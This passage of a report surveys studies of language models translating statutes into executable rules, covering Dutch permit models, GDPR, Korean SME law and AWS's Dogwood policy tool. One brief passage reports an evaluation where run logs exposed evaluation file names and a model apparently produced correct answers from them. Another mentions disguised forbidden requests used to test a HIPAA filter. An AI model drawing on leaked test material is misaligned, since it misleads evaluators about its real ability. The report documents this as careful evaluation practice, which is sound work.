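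This method misses errors that both encoders make, and several bankruptcy teams independently made the same error about students and fraud. Encoders also cannot always get an authoritative answer to an open question. For example, Australia's constitution prevents its federal courts from advising on a statute's meaning before there is an actual dispute.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Agreeing on predicates before writing any rules has the best quantitative support, which comes from the Australian experiment. But a shared list of predicates can also introduce the same mistake into every encoding. If the three assistants had agreed on a single predicate for "research or study", their encodings would have been more similar, but all three would have departed from the court's approach.

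In pair coding, one person writes while another checks each line. The Australian team used it outside the experiment and found it helpful for learning, but did not compare it with working alone. Escher and colleagues studied four pairs of computer scientists and five who worked alone. One pair built a correct tool and none of the five did, so the two groups differed by only one tool.

In the transcripts, partners who divided up the legal research accepted whatever the other reported. Partners who researched together argued, and in one case this corrected a partner who thought "debtor" meant the person who is owed money. The successful pair also began with a disagreement. One partner thought the rules on the different debts depended on each other, but the other looked up the statute and changed their partner's mind.

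Written interpretation logs are meant to preserve such decisions. Suffolk LIT Lab's *Representing Law as Code* recommends that legal experts write out every rule in plain "if A and B, then C" sentences before anyone programs it, because experts can review those more easily than code. The Australian assistants marked vague terms with an asterisk and added a note that later readers should consult the case law. Neither source measures whether these practices prevent errors.

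In the bankruptcy study, five of the six mixed teams wrote down their design, usually as an outline of questions or a flowchart, but most of them still built faulty tools. Some outlines did not show whether a "yes" ended the questionnaire or led to the next question. One flowchart ended as soon as the user reported a debt from fraud. Programmers also treated the written design as final and ignored corrections that the law student made aloud.

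The one mixed team that succeeded kept returning to the statute. The law student read out court decisions, asked what each program file did, and finally wrote the design in a form close to code, while the programmer's questions changed the design. Few teams have time to do this with a long statute, but they could at least have the lawyer write the tests. In three of the six mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. Three kinds of debt can combine in only eight ways, and a tool that stops at the first debt it finds would give incomplete advice in the four that involve more than one. Escher and colleagues found the faults by running invented debtors with such combinations through each tool.

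Drafting law and code together would let drafters fix ambiguities before a law takes effect. Someone encoding the archive's house rule, for example, could ask its author whether consent alone is enough, and the author could rewrite the sentence. There is little evidence for this remedy. New Zealand's 2018 trial used laws already in force, so it could not show whether joint drafting would have prevented their ambiguities. Joint drafting also cannot remove vagueness that legislators want. A parliament may choose "undue hardship" so that judges can consider each debtor's circumstances, and replacing that phrase with an income threshold would change the law.

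## How faithfully language models translate legal text

Encoding legal text takes so long partly because few people know both law and programming. A language model can write a first draft. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, used language models to turn Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act into 51 rules. The run took about an hour and cost $3.50, and they estimate that experienced annotators would have needed four to seven hours. Whether such drafts remove the bottleneck depends on how often they are wrong and how much work it takes to find the errors.

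### Rebuilding the Dutch permit models

The Dutch permit models make an unusually good test because citizens already rely on the versions that people wrote. Graus asked GPT-5.1 to write each of the 95 models from the law, using one of four kinds of input:

- the legal articles alone
- the articles, with labels for who acts, what they do, to what and for whom
- the articles, with the official model's inputs and outputs, such as the question "Is the rotor more than two metres in diameter?" and the possible results
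- the articles with both additions

Every prompt also included one other Dutch model as an example. Using five different examples for each model and kind of input produced 95 × 4 × 5 = 1,900 drafts.

Graus compared the drafts with the official versions in two ways. Structural similarity, scored from 0 to 1, compares the shapes of the two diagrams, such as the number of steps between an input and the result. Outcome equivalence compares their decisions on test cases. Graus could measure outcome equivalence only for drafts that used the official inputs, and only for 58 models with few enough input combinations to test them all.

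| What GPT-5.1 received | Similarity: which duty applies (50 models) | Similarity: is the application complete (45) | Same decision: which duty applies (24) | Same decision: is the application complete (34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles only | 0.315 | 0.356 | – | – |
| Articles and labels | 0.320 | 0.430 | – | – |
| Articles, inputs and outputs | 0.433 | 0.549 | 40.2% | 59.2% |
| All of these | 0.432 | 0.551 | 42.6% | 60.4% |

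Specifying the inputs and outputs raised structural similarity by 37% in the first group and 54% in the second, and adding the labels produced almost no further gain. When GPT-5.1 had to choose its own inputs, it created about 1.5 times as many as the official versions have. The better results therefore depend on a person first deciding which facts matter, which is a large part of an encoder's work.

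Across the 58 models, the drafts matched the official decision in 51.3% of tests without the labels and 53.1% with them. The completeness checks return only yes or no, so random guessing would match half the time, which makes 60% a modest score.

Some drafts were much better than average. If only the best of five runs counts, 19 of the 58 models matched on every test and 29 matched on at least 90%. But an agency encoding a new law has no official version to compare its five drafts with, so it can't identify the best one this way.

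Some features of the test probably made GPT-5.1 look worse than it was. Graus turned off its step-by-step reasoning and gave it a single example. The tests also included the 17 models with an input permanently set to "false", a setting nobody could infer from the law. Without them, the match for models about duties rises from 42.6% to 57.3%. But the outcome tests left out the models with the most inputs, which are probably harder to write.

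Long sentences also make translations less faithful. For the models about duties, structural similarity was 0.56 where the law's sentences averaged 10 to 14 words and 0.22 where they averaged 17 to 24. The first sentence of Article 14(5) has about 70 words.

### Same shape, different decisions

One of the Dutch models checks whether a notification about a wind turbine's noise is complete. GPT-5.1's draft had almost the same structure as the official version (similarity 0.85) but gave the same answer in only 30% of tests. If all its answers were yes or no, reversing them all would have raised the score to 70%.

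This can happen because the similarity measure records only whether each node is an input, a decision table or a result, not the rules inside the tables. Suppose a language model translates the exception in Article 14(5) as "*L* or *D*" instead of "*L* and *D*", where *L* means police or border use and *D* means that the two-person check is disproportionate under the law. The diagram doesn't change, so the similarity is a perfect 1. But the rule now exempts every police force, including those whose national law keeps the check.

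In contrast, a draft model about alarm systems had a similarity of 0.37 to the official version but agreed with it on every test. The draft had two decision tables and the official version had nine. Much of the difference was due to redundant tables, since the official Dutch models contain many that pass their input on unchanged. GPT-5.1 left out between 83% and 100% of these.

Even the successful alarm draft may have a gap, because two of its four inputs no longer affect anything. The official version requires an answer to those two questions but accepts either "yes" or "no". The tests always supplied an answer, so they didn't check what the draft does when an applicant leaves one blank.

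The two measures often disagreed. Among drafts with a similarity of at least 0.5, 36% gave the official decision in fewer than half of the tests. Outcome equivalence is the better measure for a rule engine, but it can also mislead. Article 14(5) rules out only 3 of the 16 combinations of its four yes-or-no facts, so a program that allowed everything would match on the other 13 and score 81%. Tests of a prohibition therefore need plenty of cases that the engine should refuse.

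### Lost exceptions and altered wording

*Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (Singhal and Breaux, 2025) examined which parts of a legal text a model gets wrong. GPT-4o translated US state data breach laws, which determine when a company has to tell people that somebody has accessed their data. For each paragraph, it wrote Python code that recorded the rules, conditions, exceptions and cross-references. Singhal had already translated all 332 paragraphs of 13 such laws by hand, which took two weeks.

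On the 182 test paragraphs, the code passed 89.4% of the checks. But the code for each paragraph had to pass 22 checks, so it often contained an error even when it passed most of them. GPT-4o got everything right in 40% of paragraphs on the first try and in 62.1% within three tries. When asked for the same information as a plain list of fields, it got everything right in only 31.2% of paragraphs within three tries.

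GPT-4o did well on definitions and badly on exemptions and the links between provisions. It correctly identified 37.5% of the exemptions, and only about a third of the relationships it reported between rules were right. A missing link can change what a rule permits. In Maryland, a company may delay telling people about a breach if a law enforcement agency determines that the notice would impede an investigation. The next paragraph of the statute requires the notice as soon as reasonably practicable after the agency determines that it would no longer impede the investigation. A translation that loses the link between these paragraphs would let the company delay indefinitely.

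The checks required nearly the same wording as the human version, so some of the failures were probably harmless. The checks also didn't apply the rules to any cases, so the study can't show how often a faulty paragraph would lead to a wrong decision.

*Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* describes the errors themselves. Its researchers gave a customised version of ChatGPT-5 one fixed prompt for Article 6 of the GDPR, which lists the lawful grounds for processing personal data. ChatGPT-5 had to find the related articles and recitals, combine them into a rule, and write the rule first as if-then sentences and then as a Prolog program. Legal experts compared the sentences with the law. They gave no accuracy score, but they found errors of several kinds:

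- **A factor became a fixed rule.** When deciding whether somebody gave consent freely, one factor to weigh "inter alia" (among others) is whether a company made its service conditional on consent it didn't need. ChatGPT-5 wrote that such consent is never free.
- **A condition disappeared.** A company may process data to prepare a contract only if the person has asked it to. One of the sub-rules left out the request.
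- **New words appeared.** A sub-rule about legal obligations contained the phrase "without an EU legal mandate", which is not in the source text.
- **A term became narrower.** "Vital interest" became an interest essential for life or physical integrity.

The last of these is debatable, because Recital 46 of the GDPR refers to interests essential for someone's life. The others would be hard to notice by running the program, which would still return clear answers. Wiles had the same problem with the much older GPT-4. Three of its four translations ran and looked correct but encoded the wrong norm. One of them imposed a duty on the wrong people, although its code comments gave the correct result.

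### Rules from the AI Act and privacy law

Datla and colleagues tested a longer process, which they call Policy→Tests. Software splits a document into paragraphs, and a language model extracts rules into a fixed form with fields such as the actor, conditions, exceptions and requirement. A second prompt looks for faults, a third repairs them, and the software then merges duplicates. The process produced 427 rules in all, including 385 from these documents:

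| Document | Rules | Rules with a clear pass-or-fail test | Passages covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8 to 15 | 51 | 33.3% | 55% |
| NIST's AI risk framework | 117 | 43.6% | 71% |
| US health privacy rule (HIPAA) | 77 | 85.7% | 76% |
| Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard | 140 | 75.0% | 75% |

The last column gives the share of passages in which the software found a rule, out of those in which human annotators found one. The AI Act had the lowest figures in both columns. The software found a rule in only 11 of the 20 passages, and by the language model's own assessment, only 17 of the 51 rules had a clear test. None of those 17 could be tested from an AI system's inputs and outputs alone, so a checker would need other evidence, such as logs or documents.

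Datla and colleagues say that their rules closely match those written by people, but the match is closer for where the rules are than for what they contain. On a scale from 0 to 1, the contents scored between 0.24 and 0.30 for similarity to the human versions. In another test, GPT-5-mini covered 93% of passages, but its contents scored only 0.36. The fault-finding and repair steps raised this to 0.39. With GPT-4o-mini, the same steps improved the contents but reduced coverage from 89% to 80%. The researchers report that the process can blur "may", "should" and "shall", which is a serious fault in a legal rule.

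Rules produced this way can still be useful. Filtering an assistant's answers with three of the HIPAA rules reduced the violation rate, as judged by a language model, from 34% to 5% on 60 prompts. Forty of the prompts were attempts to disguise or combine forbidden requests.

*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) measured whether translated rules lead to the right verdict on a case. For each provision, GPT-5 wrote code that tests whether the provision applies and whether the organisation complied, and records any effects on other provisions. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, then answered the questions about each case that the code relies on. The table gives F1 scores (out of 100), which penalise both missed violations and false alarms.

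| Law | Qwen2.5-7B without rules | Best other method | Code-as-Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 46.0 | 87.6 | 90.7 |
| GDPR | 43.5 | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| South Korean privacy law | 29.4 | 43.0 | 55.3 |

The Korean cases came from 406 decisions by the country's privacy regulator. In one, an organisation gave 170 million facial images to outside companies in June 2020 and published the details in October 2021. Korean law requires these details to be available at any time. A language model without rules found no violation because the details were public. Code-as-Auditor checks separately who acted, what they did, when and where, so it detected the gap of more than a year.

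Still, its results on the Korean cases imply that more than half of the violations it reported were false alarms. The AI Act cases came from a benchmark that mixes real court cases with synthetic ones, so the score of 90.7 may overstate how well the method would work in practice. A wrong verdict could also come from the smaller model misreading the facts, so the scores don't measure translation quality alone.

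Before the code is used, GPT-5 scores and revises its draft for up to ten rounds, using criteria such as logical completeness. Without these rounds, the code didn't run. With 14 rounds, the score on the Korean law fell by 16.3 points. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the process shows that the code is well formed, "but not that the encoding preserves the meaning of the statutory text".

### Transitional provisions and newer models

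A transitional provision determines how a new law affects people whom the old law already covered. It is often separate from the main rule, so an encoder can easily leave it out. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* shows how much this omission matters for South Korea's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. Jinhyung Bae wrote a program that applies the definition and compared its results with 10,901 statements that 1,677 listed companies had made about their own status in annual reports.

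In 2015, the law replaced limits on staff and capital with limits on revenue. Companies that qualified under the old limits kept their status until 31 March 2018, but this rule appears in an addendum to the amending decree, not in the definition. For 2015 to 2017, the program's results matched 83–86% of the companies' statements without the addendum. Adding the addendum and a related limit on grace periods raised this to 89–90%. Agreement barely changed when Bae applied the 2025 revenue limits to all the earlier years.

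The addendum also shows how grading a translation against one person's reading can go wrong. Companies that outgrow the limits normally keep their status for a three-year grace period. The addendum can mean either that the companies it protects never get this period or that they just can't use it before April 2018. Bae's program follows the first reading. The two readings give different results for 189 company statements, 130 of which match the first. No court has decided the question, and companies may misjudge their own status, so a language model that chose the second reading would not clearly be wrong.

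The study also tested three much newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, as well as the older GPT-OSS 120B. In November 2026, each wrote programs for the definition after receiving different selections of the law. These are Gemini's results:

| Legal text supplied | Agreement with Bae's program | Agreement with the companies' statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 86.6% |
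| Current law only | 94.5% | 86.3% |
| Main provisions in force at the time | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| Exactly the provisions needed | 98.9% | 89.0% |

When given the right provisions, Gemini reproduced Bae's reading almost perfectly. But Bae's program agrees with only 89.1% of the companies' statements, partly because it leaves out tests of who owns a company, so a language model that copied it exactly would also copy its errors.

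For companies that the addendum protects, the result could depend on which text the model had. In the reports for 2015, programs written by Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with 93.5% of these companies' statements when the model had the addendum and with 34.8% when it had only the main provisions. Sometimes a model got the right answer for the wrong reason. Working from current law, Gemini gave the protected companies the ordinary grace period, which produced the same results as the correct rule until 2018, so a test on the early years would not have revealed the mistake.

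These results suggest that the older figures understate how well current models can turn a known set of provisions into code. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-5.1 ran without reasoning. The results are weaker evidence of how often a current model would choose the wrong provisions, because the Korean study covers one definition and its author specified the inputs. Nobody has rerun the Dutch, Maryland or GDPR tests on the newest models in these studies, though doing so would take few resources.

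Such tests are also harder to run on newer models. Bae withdrew a first round because the logs of 33 of its 78 runs contained names of evaluation files. In that round, Gemini produced the correct revenue limit every time without being given the text of any law. When Bae ran Gemini in a separate folder, it produced the correct limit in 60% of cases.

Article 14(5) also has a transitional exemption in Article 111, which generally covers systems already on the market before 2 December 2027. A model that receives only Article 14 could therefore block captions that the law allows.

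### Amazon's tool for writing Dogwood rules

Companies can already buy this kind of translation. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that teams could write rules for agents in plain language and have them converted to Cedar. In August, AWS extended the tool to Dogwood, whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier actions. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes four steps:

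1. The tool splits the document into single rules.
2. It sets aside any rule that Dogwood can't express.
3. A language model translates the rest, using a list of the agent's tools and their inputs and outputs.
4. Dogwood's own software checks the syntax and the names. If it rejects a rule, the model tries again with the error message.

The list of tools has the same purpose as the inputs and outputs in the Dutch experiment. Here, software generates it from the agent's existing tools, so nobody has to write it. The second step is also sensible, because a forced translation could pass every check and enforce something else. AWS gives examples of rules that the tool would set aside:

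- "Act in the customer's best financial interest" doesn't refer to any particular action.
- Removing a social security number from a note would require the engine to change a tool call, but it can only allow or refuse one.
- A ban on transfers at weekends needs a calendar, which Dogwood lacks.
- A daily limit across all of a customer's sessions is impossible because the engine sees one session at a time.

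A translated rule can still fail when another rule is added, as one of AWS's own examples shows. A bank's rule reads "Do not initiate a transfer unless the caller's identity has been verified", and the verification must be for the same account and within the previous 15 minutes. The tool translates this prohibition into a permit rule for verified callers, which works as long as no other rule permits transfers. If the bank later added a rule permitting transfers of up to $100 between a customer's own accounts, the agent could transfer $100 for a caller it hadn't verified. A forbid rule with an "unless" clause would still block the transfer, and AWS uses that form in another example, on refunds above $500.

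Other mistakes come from ambiguous English. A cap on money "transferred" could count attempts or only completed transfers, and the tool counts attempts. AWS advises authors to state which they mean and to give exact time limits and thresholds. The tool returns each rule next to its original sentence, and AWS warns that the tool's checks don't confirm that the rule means what the author intended. AWS gives no figures on how often the translations are right.

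### Ways of checking a translation

Each way of checking a draft finds some errors and misses others. Most of the examples in the table are possible mistakes in an encoding of Article 14(5).

| Check | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Matching quotations | A rule that the reviewers must work in different departments, based on words that aren't in the Act | A rule that quotes "at least two natural persons" but counts log entries |
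| Generated test cases | Counting log entries, if a test has Anna confirm twice and expects a refusal | The same mistake, if whoever wrote the test also expected "allow" |
| Formal checks | Two rules that require and forbid the same action | An exception for all police use, which is consistent but wrong |
| Expert review | A dropped "inter alia" | The timing error in the DAPRECO rule on consent, which legal experts had reviewed |
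| Outside records | A missing transitional provision | A misreading that the people who made the records share |

Quotations take the least work to check. HEXIS, the system by WorldBuilder013 and Li that turns instructions for agents into state machines, prompts a language model to support each rule with a quotation and keeps the rule only if those words occur in the source. This would remove a rule based only on an invented sentence, but not the invented phrase about an "EU legal mandate" if the model had quoted a real sentence and added the phrase afterwards.

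HEXIS also replays recorded runs after each change to a machine and rejects the change if an earlier run no longer works. This protects behaviour that somebody has already accepted, but if the first version was wrong, it also preserves the error.

Generated tests work best when someone other than the translator supplies the expected answers. If one model writes both the rule and the tests, a single misreading can affect both. A lawyer can avoid this by writing the expected answers before seeing the code. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* mentions another approach, in which Vernie and Grabmair (2026) used a solver to find inputs on which language models' versions of EU provisions disagree. This misses any error that all the versions share, as it does when people write them.

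Formal checks range from AWS's test for unknown names to the solver that Datla and colleagues use to look for contradictions. They are useful for catching errors that a tired reader would overlook, such as one misspelt fact among hundreds. Expert review is the only one of these checks that compares the whole rule with the meaning of the law. It is also the slowest, and Graus proposes using experts only to specify the inputs and outputs before the model starts and to verify the draft afterwards.

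Outside records test the encoder's reading as well as the code. They need careful cleaning, because a few wrong labels can change the result. In Bae's first version of the data, the companies' statements were split almost evenly between the two readings of the addendum, and they favoured his reading only after an audit corrected the labels. A new law has no such records, and regulators can't begin to supply any for Article 14(5) until it starts to apply in December 2027.
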